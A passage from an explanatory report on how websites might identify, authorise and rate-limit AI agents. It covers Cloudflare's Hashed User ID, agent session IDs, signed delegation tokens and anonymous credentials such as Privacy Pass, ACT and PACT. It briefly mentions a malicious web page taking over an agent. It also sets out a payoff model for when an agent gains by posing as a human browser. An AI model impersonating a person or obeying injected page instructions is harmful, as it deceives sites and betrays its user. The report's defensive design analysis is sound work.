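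If sites treated listed and unlisted agents exactly the same, operators would have much less reason to sign. As a compromise, sites could let unlisted visitors read pages at a modest rate and give listed agents extras, such as higher limits or access to the checkout. An archivist could then work slowly without anyone's approval, and an operator with a good record would still benefit from identifying itself. However, a scraper could get around the limit by spreading its requests over many addresses.

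Lee and Becker concede that their system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest private rate limiting for small sources of traffic. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* announced an initiative with other browser makers and Cloudflare to deal with abusive bots while keeping the web anonymous by default.

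## Linking an agent to the person it acts for

A shop can use a list of approved agents to decide which operators to admit, but one operator's agent may serve thousands of customers under the same name. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent at a shop, and 20 of them keep ordering goods and falsely reporting that nothing arrived. Each of the 20 costs the shop $1,500 a year, and each of the other 980 brings in $20 of profit. The shop loses $30,000 on the cheats and earns $19,600 from everyone else, so it should block the agent if it can't block individual customers. If it could ban only the 20, it would keep the $19,600. Cloudflare makes the same point about attacks from an agent platform, where a block also stops honest users "who just want to order pizza".

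A site that can act against one user is therefore less likely to block an honestly named agent. This lower chance of blocking, b, gives the operator less reason to use a false name. But the site must learn something about the user, and users may not want that.

### Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) appeared on 5 November, a few weeks after the wave of blocks against personal agents. Rijo reports that its author, Bryan Becker, lists 14 problems that agents create for websites, including disputed orders, abused passwords and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the advertisements.

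The paper is mainly about hosted agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which run on their operator's computers. Like a VPN, a hosted agent sits between the user and the site. Sites used to be able to block VPNs and ask people to switch them off. Becker argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, though the paper gives no figure for their current share.

Cloudflare proposes the Intermediation Principle, under which the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". When a user sends an agent, the site should be able to recognise and serve that user, and hold them accountable, as if they had visited the site themselves. It should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, because an agent can work continuously and do many things at once.

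The principle also limits how much a site may ask about the person an agent acts for. Someone who opens a news article in a browser doesn't give a name, so a publisher that demanded the person's name from their agent would be asking for more than it got before. The principle therefore supports identification mostly where the site already required it, such as at a login or a checkout.

The paper also announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which is to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Rijo notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members. Whether they include Meta and OpenAI matters a good deal, since only an agent's operator can tell a site which of the operator's users is behind a request. Cloudflare's paying customers are mostly the websites, and it also has products to sell in this area. Burt (2026), in *Cloudflare launches digital wallet, tools for agentic AI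 identity and governance*, reported in August on its tools for agent identity and payments.

### How much a shop could learn

Becker's paper grades user identity on a four-level scale. The five cases in the table below show what such a scale has to distinguish when a user's hosted agent is buying a blood pressure monitor. They are examples made for this report, not the paper's levels.

| What the shop receives | What it learns about the user | What it can do if something goes wrong |
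|---|---|---|
| The operator's signature | One of this operator's users wants a monitor | Complain to the operator or block all its users |
| Proof that the user approved a purchase of up to $80 | Somebody approved this purchase | Show that the order was within the limit |
| A pseudonym that the user has only at this shop | This user also returned two items last month | Limit or ban this user |
| A login to the user's shop account | Past orders, email address, perhaps a home address | Send a refund, ask a question or close the account |
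| A verified legal name | Who the user is outside the shop as well | Sue, or go to the police |

Each row gives the shop more power over dishonest customers than the row before, but it also tells the shop more about its customers, including honest ones. The order isn't strict, because a shop may have a customer's login without any proof that the customer approved this purchase. A shop that delivers goods needs an address, so it will usually learn roughly who the buyer is. Withholding a customer's name therefore protects them more while their agent is reading and comparing products than when it orders something for delivery.

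### The Hashed User ID

While the coalition works on standards, Cloudflare is offering sites a narrower tool, the Hashed User ID, with which they can act against one account behind a shared agent. It had already introduced identifiers of that name against account fraud in general. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, describes them in enough detail to follow a login:

1. The user, or the agent, enters a username on the site's login page.
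2. Cloudflare converts the username into a string that means nothing by itself. The same username at the same site always gives the same string.
3. The site's owner sees what each string has been doing and can write a rule that blocks one of them.

Lee says Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username for this service. Site owners have to turn the feature on, and during early access Cloudflare offered it only to large customers that pay for its bot management. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) announces a dashboard for investigating accounts using the strings.

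This would deal with the 20 cheats if they have accounts at the shop. It wouldn't help a publisher whose readers never log in, or a shop that allows guest checkout. A banned user can also open a new account, although Lee argues that creating credible accounts repeatedly is much harder than changing IP addresses. If a thief's agent logs in with a stolen password, the string belongs to the victim, so the shop bans the wrong person.

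Hosted agents may also make some of the signals that sites use to decide whom to ban less reliable. Lee gives the example of a suspicious account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. An honest user's agent might produce the same pattern if its operator moves work between data centres.

### Matching identifiers across sites

Whether two sites could match their users' strings depends on how the strings are made. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and working backwards from the string to the text is impractical. Suppose every site simply used

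ID = H(username).

If the ID is a hash of the person's email address, someone who logs in as ann@example.com at a pharmacy and a bookshop would have the same ID at both, and the two companies could compare lists to find that they share her as a customer. An outsider could also identify her by hashing known addresses until one matches her ID. At ten million hashes a second, trying a billion addresses takes 100 seconds.

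Adding a secret key that differs from site to site prevents both:

ID = H(key of this site, username).

Ann now has unrelated IDs at the pharmacy and the bookshop, and an outsider without the keys can't test guesses about whose they are. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* says that its identifiers are unique to each customer's zone, which is roughly one domain, so comparing two sites' lists should reveal no matches. Its description uses both "hashed" and "encrypted". The difference matters because whoever holds the key can reverse encryption.

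The hash mainly protects Ann from someone who sees only the security logs, though. The pharmacy and the bookshop both know her email address from her accounts, so they can compare addresses and ignore the hashes. Cloudflare handles logins at a great many sites and could in principle link them as the usernames pass through. The obstacle is its practice of not keeping the usernames.

### An ID for each session

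A Hashed User ID belongs to one account at one site, so it can't help trace an agent that misbehaves at several sites. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier that would go with the agent everywhere. It would identify an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with an AI system, by combining a part shared by every instance of the system with a part unique to that session.

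For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest that the ID also carry or link to a document describing the system, a record of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The operator would attach the ID to each request, so any service the agent contacted could read it. Auditors and regulators might get it later from records. Chan and colleagues would attach information about the user only where the stakes are high, and suggest that perhaps only government authorities should be able to read that information.

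In one scenario described by Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam telephone calls, and the agent starts several others, possibly at different AI companies, to do the calling. If the telephone company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call, investigators can follow the links from the callers to the original agent. They can then ask its operator, with a warrant if necessary, which user was behind it. Chan and colleagues note that the police could also trace IP addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

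Their case seems stronger for an agent that malfunctions. If an agent starts flooding discussion forums with spam while its user isn't watching, each forum can cut off its access, but the agent will move on to the next one. With a shared ID, the operator gets several complaints about the same session and can stop it without affecting anyone else. The airline needed this too in the earlier example, where an agent reserved forty seats and paid for none.

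An ID like this could easily become a tracking tool. Sites could record it as they record cookies, and a long-lived agent would leave a detailed trail of what its user wants. The operator's table of which session belongs to which user would attract hackers, and a government could demand it. A stolen or forged ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which develops the idea further, adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

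For these reasons Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. Even there, they thought services should admit agents without an ID, perhaps while allowing them fewer requests.

### A signed record of permission

An ID for the session doesn't show whether the user allowed what the agent is doing. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, concentrated on that. They extend OAuth 2.0, the system by which someone can let a calendar service read their itinerary from an airline without giving it their airline password, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the person is. The agent would carry three signed records, or tokens:

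- The user's ID token says who the user is. An identity provider such as Google issues it, as it already does when people log in to other sites with a Google account.
- The agent's ID token says which agent this is. It may also list what the agent can and can't do.
- The delegation token says what this user lets this agent do, and until when. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.

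For the blood pressure monitor, the delegation token might allow one purchase of up to $80 at this shop before Friday. The shop checks the signatures and the limits before it accepts the order. The token can also include an address where the shop can check whether the user has withdrawn permission.

Writing the limits is harder than checking them. Most people would rather say "don't spend too much" than fill in a form, but software can't reliably enforce such a vague instruction. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate the user's words into exact rules, which the user then approves. They admit that people may miss mistakes in the translation, and that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them without reading. But exact rules still hold if a malicious web page takes over the agent, so an agent with an $80 spending limit can lose at most $80.

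A monthly spending limit works only if somebody tracks the total. Suppose an agent may spend $500 a month and sends $300 orders to two shops at the same time. Each order is within the limit, so both shops accept, and the user has spent $600. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets aside the money before approving an order and then issues a credential that works only once. The second order would fail because only $200 would be left.

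Of the two proposals, the delegation record seems to have come closer to use. *Provable Authority* lists several industry protocols for payments by agents, including one from Google in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of the order. It mentions nothing comparable for IDs that follow a session from site to site.

| | Hashed User ID | Chan and colleagues' ID | South and colleagues' tokens |
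|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | An account at one site | One session with an agent | The user, the agent and what the user allowed |
| Who creates it | Cloudflare | The agent's operator | The identity provider and the user |
| Who can read it | The site's owner | Any service the agent contacts, with some fields perhaps only for authorities | Any service to which the agent presents it |
| Main privacy risk | Cloudflare handles logins at many sites | Sites can track the session | The identity provider can see where the agent goes |

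### The IETF meeting of November 2026

Identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). The OAuth working group held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on how pieces of software identify themselves to each other. The IETF also held an exploratory session called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. It uses such sessions to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to form a new working group.

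The joint session discussed an ambiguity in OAuth, which gives each client an identifier. People haven't always been clear about whether that identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The distinction made little difference for a calendar service, but it matters more when an agent starts a second agent to handle part of a job, because the site may need to check which agent is making a request, who started that agent, and whether the user's permission extends to it. Chan and colleagues had faced the same question with their links between parent and child agents.

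### The case for accountability

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent exceeds its user's budget or buys something the user ruled out, someone has to bear the loss, and a record of who allowed what would help decide who should bear it.

Under the existing legal doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what their representative does if an outsider could reasonably believe the person had approved it. South and colleagues say it's uncertain how the doctrine will apply to AI agents. A signed delegation would make it less necessary, because the shop could check the user's approval instead of guessing from appearances.

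The record can also be used against the shop. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which encourages parties to agree on a procedure for catching errors. If one party skips the procedure and misses an error that the procedure would have caught, the other may be able to cancel the deal. If a delegation token counted as such a procedure, a shop that ignored an $80 limit and sold the agent a $300 monitor might have to take it back. That seems fair, because the shop could easily have prevented the mistake.

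A record of permission is less helpful for deciding who is responsible when the agent stays within its limits. If the agent buys the wrong monitor for $75, the token proves only that the user allowed a purchase of that size. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer, and lost. The case offers limited guidance on who should pay for a personal agent's mistake, because Air Canada ran its chatbot itself. With a personal agent, the user gives the instruction, a company runs the software, and a different company may have trained the model.

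### What an agent's requests reveal

Flanagan objects that an agent's requests can reveal a person's purposes as well as their actions. Someone who browses several airlines' websites reveals an interest in flying, but they may tell an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays below a certain price and arrives in time for a job interview they are keeping from their employer. If the agent passes on these requirements, the airline learns about the person's health, budget and job hunt.

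The proposals for accountability could make this worse. South and colleagues suggest that the delegation token might include a summary of the agent's goal, so that a site can direct the agent to the right page. This is convenient for both sides, but the site also learns what the user wants and perhaps how badly. For example, a shop that learns a customer needs the monitor by Friday has less reason to offer a discount.

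Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services connect what a person does in different parts of their life. A site can know that it's dealing with an agent without knowing who the user is, but the information that makes it trust the agent could still identify the user. People have spent years trying to limit tracking by cookies, and a permanent ID for each person's agent would undo much of that work.

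South and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own design. The identity provider takes part whenever an agent signs in somewhere, so it could record all the services a person's agent uses. They mention two remedies. The provider could give the user a different pseudonym at each site, which stops sites from linking their records of the user but still lets the provider see which services the agent uses. Or the user could hold verifiable credentials, which are signed statements, and show each site only the parts it needs without involving the provider each time. The second remedy protects privacy better, but less software exists to support it, for example for cancelling a credential.

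### Proving permission without giving a name

Much of the conflict comes from treating permission and identity as one thing. Flanagan points out that a site can confirm that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. Similarly, a cinema can check a ticket without learning who bought it. The earlier distinction between authentication and authorization applies to the user as well as the agent.

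The shop's various needs also call for different facts:

| What the shop wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Accept an order | Proof that the user approved it, and payment |
| Give a refund | The order number and a way to return the money |
| Ban a dishonest customer | A pseudonym that stays the same at this shop |
| Stop a malfunctioning agent | The session's ID and a contact at the operator |
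| Sue a customer | A legal name |

Only the last row requires a name, and few orders end in court. The operator could therefore keep the person's name and give the shop a pseudonym, with a rule for when the operator must reveal more, such as after a court order. A site that only wants to limit the number of requests may not need even the pseudonym.

This arrangement depends heavily on the operator. A ban does little if the banned user can get a new pseudonym by opening another account with the operator, which has an incentive to allow this because it earns money from that user. The shop can threaten to block the whole agent if its bans don't hold, which is crude but gives the operator a reason to enforce them. An operator that runs agents on its own computers also knows everything they do, under this or any of the other schemes. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop avoids that, but then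 no operator vouches for the pseudonym, and the shop has to trust a stranger or ask for a name.

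## Anonymous credentials: limiting abuse without names

Anonymous credentials let a site limit how many requests each visitor sends without using a name or pseudonym. The visitor presents a cryptographic token showing that its holder has some property, such as being within a usage limit, without revealing who the holder is.

### "Pick two"

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), published in April, describes a trilemma for anyone who limits access to a website. The system can be decentralized, anonymous and accountable, but its designers have to "pick two":

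- **Decentralized and anonymous.** This is how the web works by default. A client that a site has blocked can return under a new account with its reputation undamaged.
- **Decentralized and accountable.** "Log in with" buttons work this way. The visitor needs an account, and the company behind the button learns which sites they use.
- **Anonymous and accountable.** This would probably need rules and somebody to enforce them. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that provides both for the same party.

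This claim describes existing systems. Cloudflare doesn't define the three terms precisely or prove that they conflict. In the same post, Cloudflare calls decentralization mandatory on the open web and sets out to build something private, open and accountable, which would be pointless if the combination were impossible.

It can nearly be proved that blocking an identity achieves nothing if anyone can create new identities for free and no site can link them to each other. But an organisation that issues identities can make them costly, for example by giving one to each paying subscriber. Decentralization still makes blocking somewhat less effective, because a visitor who has lost one identity can get another from a different organisation.

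Holding a visitor accountable for misbehaving can mean taking away their access or making them answer for the damage. Anonymous credentials make it possible to take away access, but they don't identify anyone a shop could sue.

### A token that nobody can trace

Most of the current proposals build on Privacy Pass, now an IETF standard. According to Mozilla, it dates from 2018 and originally spared users of Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses, from solving endless CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it could limit AI agents. Suppose Ann runs an agent on her laptop and has an account with the AI company that supplies its model:

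1. Ann logs in to the AI company, which checks that she hasn't used up her allowance. It vouches for her to an issuer, which signs tokens.
2. Her software makes up a random string, the nullifier. It disguises, or "blinds", the string and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the blinded string without being able to read it.
4. Ann's software removes the blinding. It now has the original string and a valid signature on it, which together make up the token.
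5. The agent shows the token to a shop. The shop checks the signature and looks for the nullifier on its list of used ones. If the token is new, the shop serves the page and adds the nullifier to the list.

The AI company knows who Ann is but not where she spends her tokens, and the shop can tell that a token is valid but not who spent it.

In one common version the signatures use RSA. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by N. The issuer chooses the numbers so that raising something to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original. If m is the number to sign and r is a random number, then:

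- Ann's software sends m × rᵉ.
- The issuer raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ × r.
- The software divides by r, which leaves the signature s = mᵈ.
- The shop checks that sᵉ = m.

If N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2, Ann's software sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. Ann's software divides that by 2 to get the signature, 14. The shop receives 5 and 14, checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, and accepts.

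The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the shop saw 5 and 14. Comparing records wouldn't let them link the two pairs, because the 7 could equally have come from other tokens. If m had been 2, for example, r = 26 would have produced the same 7. Real versions use an N of more than 600 digits so that nobody can work out d and forge signatures.

### A hundred requests an hour

In Cloudflare's example, each user of an AI platform gets 100 tokens an hour. Suppose Ann's agent collects its tokens at 10:00 and has used them all on a shop's pages by 10:40. It has no new token for its 101st request, and it can't reuse an old one because the shop has already listed that token's nullifier as used. The shop can reject the request or require a CAPTCHA. It never learns that the 100 earlier requests came from one visitor.

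If 1,000 people use the same AI company and each gets tokens for 100 requests an hour, their agents can send at most 100,000 requests an hour in total. If a shop instead set a single limit of, say, 10,000 requests for everything signed with the company's name, one agent stuck in a loop could use up the allowance of all 1,000 customers. With tokens, that agent stops after 100 requests without affecting the other customers.

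In the simple version, a token stays valid for as long as the issuer's key does. If the key lasts a day, Ann's agent could save up 24 hourly batches and send 2,400 requests in one minute, so the issuer has to change its key every hour to enforce an hourly limit. The agent also can't safely spend the same token at two shops, because the shops could compare nullifiers and find that they had the same visitor. To allow 100 requests at each shop, the issuer has to provide a separate batch for each.

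The scheme also depends on the AI company counting honestly. The company has a reason to do so, because an issuer that finds it handing out too many tokens can stop accepting its word.

### From single-use tokens to a hidden balance

Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide people's IP addresses. Mozilla lists Apple, Chrome and the search company Kagi among those using the protocol. In these cases a few parties have agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them.

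A bigger problem for sites that deal with agents is that they can't cancel tokens. If Ann's agent attacks a shop with its second request, the shop can refuse that request, but the agent can still use its other 98 tokens.

Two newer designs replace the batch of tokens with one credential that the agent can use repeatedly. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes one of them, ARC, which lets a client present a credential up to a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the presentations. The same credential can give Ann's agent 100 requests at each shop that can check it. The agent can also send many requests at once, but the shop still can't cancel the credential.

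Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) solve that by putting a hidden balance inside the credential. Each time the agent presents it, the site takes the old credential and returns a new one with an adjusted balance. If the agent starts with 100 credits, and the site deducts 1 for an ordinary request and 10 for a suspicious one, the agent runs out after 60 ordinary requests and 4 suspicious ones. The site can also cut the agent off immediately by not returning a credential.

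The site does all this without seeing the balance. In simplified form, the agent sends the point cG + rH, where c is its balance, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed points on a curve like the one used for Web Bot Auth's signatures. Adding rH hides c completely. To charge x credits, the site subtracts xG, which leaves a point that represents a balance of c − x, and signs the result. The agent also has to show that its balance covers the charge. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

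Cloudflare measured what the three designs cost the server, assuming 1,000 uses. The Privacy Pass figures are for a faster alternative to RSA.

| | Privacy Pass | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A batch of single-use tokens | One credential with a fixed number of uses | One credential with a hidden balance |
| Can send several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No, it has to wait for the new credential |
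| One credential gives a separate limit at each site | No | Yes | No |
| A site can cut the agent off | No | No | Yes |
| Server time to issue 1,000 uses | 99 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Server time to check each use | 0.06 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |

The newer credentials take much less computing time to issue but more to check. Over all 1,000 uses, the server spends about 0.16 seconds on Privacy Pass, 0.74 on ARC and 1.79 on ACT, so sites would choose ACT for its flexibility and not to save computing time. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* gives the ability to cut off a client as one of three reasons to prefer ACT, and reports that Cloudflare and Google were exploring it as a way to limit AI agents.

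### PACT

These designs don't settle who should vouch for visitors on the open web, where millions of sites have no agreement with each other. In June 2026 Mozilla described a proposal called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge on a privacy-first anti-bot protocol* that Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft are also developing it.

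PACT starts from the observation that a limit per visitor is useless if an attacker can cheaply become many visitors. It has to depend on something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing. Suppose Ann pays for a VPN:

1. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor" and gives her browser a few tokens called Endorsements.
2. When she first visits a shop, her browser trades one Endorsement for a Credential. The party that issues the Credential and sets the limits is the "Moderator", usually the shop itself.
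3. On later requests the browser presents the Credential, and the Moderator raises or lowers its hidden balance according to how the visitor behaves.

In the second step, the browser proves only that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts, without revealing which. The Anchor's name could be sensitive, since an Endorsement from a clinic, for instance, would suggest that Ann is a patient there. But the Moderator then has to give every newcomer the same starting balance, and Mozilla says that in practice the weakest Anchor will determine how high that balance can be.

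Ann's agent could carry her Credential, or its operator could act as an Anchor and vouch for its agents. Schlesinger (2026), reporting on the London workshop where the design took shape, says the participants regarded an AI agent in a browser as just another user agent.

In July, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) turned the workshop's design into a draft, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. They write that if an agent carries its user's Credential, the site can't tell from the Credential whether the agent or the user sent a request. If the agent misbehaves, the user loses access. This is fairly close to what Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle requires, and the site never needs Ann's name.

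This work is at an early stage. The IETF has given MoLE a mailing list but no working group, and the drafts still contain many gaps marked "TODO".

### Anonymous bots

PACT is mainly for people and the agents in their browsers. In April 2026, Rescorla and Barnes proposed a similar system for bots in general. Their proposal was based on Privacy Pass and ARC, but the July version uses MoLE and ACT.

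A bot's operator registers with an Anchor, which might require it to be a registered company, own a domain or pay $100. The bot can then use its Endorsement at any number of sites, but only once per site in each period, so it can't keep collecting new Credentials after using up the old ones. The site enforces this with a nullifier that the bot has to calculate in a fixed way:

nullifier = F(bot's secret, site, period).

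F is a function whose inputs nobody can work out from its output. If the bot tries to register twice at the same site in the same week, the site receives the same nullifier twice. The bot's nullifier at any other site is unrelated. The formula resembles the one for Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, but here the bot holds the secret, so no company in the middle can match up its visits.

Rescorla and Barnes are unusually clear about what a site gives up in return:

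| What the site wants to do | Possible with anonymous bots? |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of requests from each bot | Yes |
| Admit only bots of a certain kind, such as those run by non-profits | Yes, if an Anchor checks for it |
| Admit only bots that have paid | Yes, if an Anchor checks for it |
| Show bots different pages from people | Perhaps, if bots and people have different Anchors |
| Block or admit one particular bot | No |
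| Audit what one bot has done | No |
| Judge a bot by its record at the site | No, the Anchor has to assess its bots |

These limits are deliberate, meant to avoid making it trivial for sites to discriminate against individual bots. They suit a newspaper that is struggling with traffic, but not the airline where an agent reserved forty seats and never paid, because the airline needs someone to contact.

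Admission by category also becomes less anonymous as the categories get narrower. An Anchor that certifies only consumer groups' price-checking bots might have a single member, and its Endorsement would then identify that member. Gillmor's price checker, a bot meant to see the same prices as an anonymous shopper, could prove that it keeps to a limit without revealing who runs it. But if the shop knows that only bots use the bot's Anchor, it can still show all of them a special price.

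### Per-agent rules without names

A website can apply a rule to a particular agent only if it can identify that agent. Suppose Meta's Muse and fifty other shopping agents all registered with the same Anchor. Amazon could admit or refuse them all, but it couldn't tell from their credentials which one was Muse. Meta would then have no reason to conceal Muse's identity, and a scraper registered with the same Anchor would have no reason to impersonate another agent in the group.

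Amazon could get around this in several ways. It could refuse anonymous credentials, or stop trusting an Anchor whose agents it dislikes. If Meta acted as the Anchor for its own agents, Amazon could leave Meta off its list of trusted Anchors, which would in effect be a per-agent rule. Muse also runs on its operator's computers, so its IP address might identify it even if the credential doesn't. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that sites can still use addresses and fingerprints. Anonymity would therefore protect an agent on Ann's laptop much better than a hosted one.

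An agent might also pose as a person if the site treats people better than credentialed bots. With the values used earlier (V = 10, P = 20, c = 0.5 and d = 0.2), posing as Chrome is worth 3.5. Suppose a site allows each agent with a credential 100 requests an hour, and access is worth proportionally less to an agent that wants more. An agent that needs 100 requests gets the full 10 by using its credential, and one that wants 200 gets 5. Posing as Chrome is worth more once an agent wants over about 285 requests an hour. A scraper that wants 1,000 would get only 1 by using its credential, although a visitor that sends so many requests is also easier to catch.

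Anonymous credentials could therefore make honesty worthwhile for most personal agents at sites that are only concerned about server load. They do little for sites like Amazon's that object to the agent itself, and they won't satisfy heavy scrapers.

### Power and exclusion

Critics say that removing visitors' names gives more power to whoever vouches for them. The rud.is post *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) warns that a few issuers will dominate and that people will farm tokens to sell. According to the post, issuers will likely respond by demanding proof from a device's hardware, which would exclude people with unapproved devices.

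Mozilla replies that any website with suitable information about its users could become an Anchor. Each site chooses its Moderator, and each Moderator chooses its Anchors, so a newcomer doesn't need permission from a dominant company.

That makes competition possible, but other features of the design favour a few large operators. Rescorla and Barnes note that having only a few Anchors would be easiest for bots, which could register once and be welcome almost everywhere. They also doubt that small sites could run their own Anchors, because bots wouldn't bother to register with them, whereas a large company that serves many sites could. Cloudflare is such a company. Schlesinger and colleagues concede that Moderators also benefit from size, because larger ones see more of each client's behaviour.

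Hiding the Anchor's identity makes it harder for new Anchors to earn trust. A Moderator that can't tell which Anchor vouched for an abuser can't easily tell good new Anchors from bad ones, so it will tend to stick with those that are well known. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports that reveal only each Anchor's overall rate of abuse. This would help a lot if it worked, but the section on it in the July draft still contained only a one-sentence note about what to discuss.

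Cloudflare itself warns that anonymous credentials could exclude people. A system that can prove someone solved a CAPTCHA can also prove they have an Apple or Google account, and sites may start to require that proof. Cloudflare proposes testing whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. If that can't hold, it says, "we should stop." This is a good test, but nobody is responsible for applying it.

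The main reply is that the alternatives are worse. Sites already require visitors to give email addresses, log in and turn off their VPNs, and many treat people who protect their privacy as bots. Under PACT, visitors without an Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do today. But Mozilla also says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. Bots will use this route to avoid the limits if a site keeps it easy, but making it harder also makes access harder for people without Endorsements.

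*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) recommends that browsers sometimes decline to present a credential they have, provided the site doesn't strictly need it. A site that turned away everyone without a credential would then also turn away some of its ordinary visitors, and would soon notice. The invented brands in Client Hints are a similar precaution.

### Bought and shared credentials

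Sharing one ACT credential gains little, since everyone who uses it spends from the same balance. An abuser gains more by collecting several. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that an abuser who holds E Endorsements and can make X requests before losing each credential can make X × E requests in total, so five Endorsements with 100 requests each allow 500.

Whether this is a serious problem depends on the price of registration. Suppose an Anchor charges $100 for a month's registration and a site allows each registered bot 100 requests an hour. A scraper needs ten registrations, costing $1,000, to make 1,000 requests an hour. Over 720 hours it can fetch 720,000 pages at about 0.14 cents each, and it can use the same registrations at other sites. This would stop a hobbyist sooner than a company that sells data. A phone number or an old account may be harder to get in bulk, but people can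 sell those too.

Rescorla and Barnes add that anonymity makes some attacks harder to spot. The attacker who tried stolen passwords at a marketplace in October stood out because more than 400,000 visits arrived under one name. If the attacker had used thousands of unlinkable credentials, the site would have had to find the pattern another way, such as from IP addresses.

ACT limits the damage from a bad Endorsement, because a site can reduce the balance or refuse to renew the credential. A Moderator can also stop trusting an Anchor that vouches for too many abusers, if it can identify that Anchor. Abuse would still be possible but harder, which may be enough for a site that can tolerate some unwanted traffic.

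### Quantum computers

The cryptography in all these schemes relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) says such a machine might arrive as early as 2029, and distinguishes two dangers. An attacker might forge credentials, or might use saved site records to work out which visits came from the same person.

Forgery is less urgent than lost anonymity because it affects only future visits, and sites can replace the system before attacks begin. Patton also expects the first attackers to have more valuable attacks available, such as impersonating Google's website. Lost anonymity is permanent because nobody can take back records that a site has already saved.

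Privacy Pass and ACT would become forgeable, but old visits would stay unlinkable, as the small RSA example shows. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the issuer's secret, but they still can't tell whether the 7 belonged to Ann's token or another, because it is consistent with both.

ARC is weaker against quantum computers. It attaches a tag to each presentation so that sites can detect repeated use, and it calculates every tag from the same secret. A quantum computer could work backwards from two tags and find that they share that secret. Patton presented a possible repair in which the tags are points on a random curve. Two points don't determine a parabola, and likewise 100 points don't determine a curve of degree 100, so a limit of 100 presentations would keep anyone from linking the tags. The computation grows with the limit, so the repair suits only small limits.

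The IETF's Privacy Pass group gave up on Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that would stay unlinkable, according to the history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). Rescorla and Barnes had already moved their proposal to Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT).

Credentials that resist both dangers exist, but they are large. Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) surveyed the candidates. One combination of existing parts took 660 milliseconds to produce a 112-kilobyte proof, whereas a client can present an ACT credential in under 2 milliseconds and 2 kilobytes. The most complete dedicated scheme needed nearly 80 kilobytes and up to half a second. A newer method was expected to need 7.5 kilobytes and under 50 milliseconds, but nobody had built a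 full credential system from it. An agent that made 100 requests an hour and attached 80 kilobytes to each would send 8 megabytes an hour to prove that it was within its limit.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that a real human is behind an account. The issuer normally gives each person only one, after checking something like a passport or meeting them face to face. The credential can use the same cryptography as the other schemes, so sites learn that the holder is a person but not which one.

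A rate-limit credential caps how many requests its holder can make, while a proof-of-humanity credential is meant to show that its holder is a person. The holder could lend the latter to an agent, so it doesn't show that a human is at the keyboard, and a real person can run an agent that floods a site with requests. A company's crawler can't have one at all, however well it behaves. Cloudflare argues that sites have both "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", so they couldn't use proof of humanity to decide whom to admit.

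A personhood credential is more useful where the number of people matters, as in a poll or a set of product reviews. It could also help the shop with 20 dishonest customers. If every account with the agent's operator needed a credential that produced one fixed pseudonym per shop, banned customers couldn't return under a new pseudonym. Unlike the proposals for anonymous bots, this would let the shop recognise returning customers, though not learn their names.

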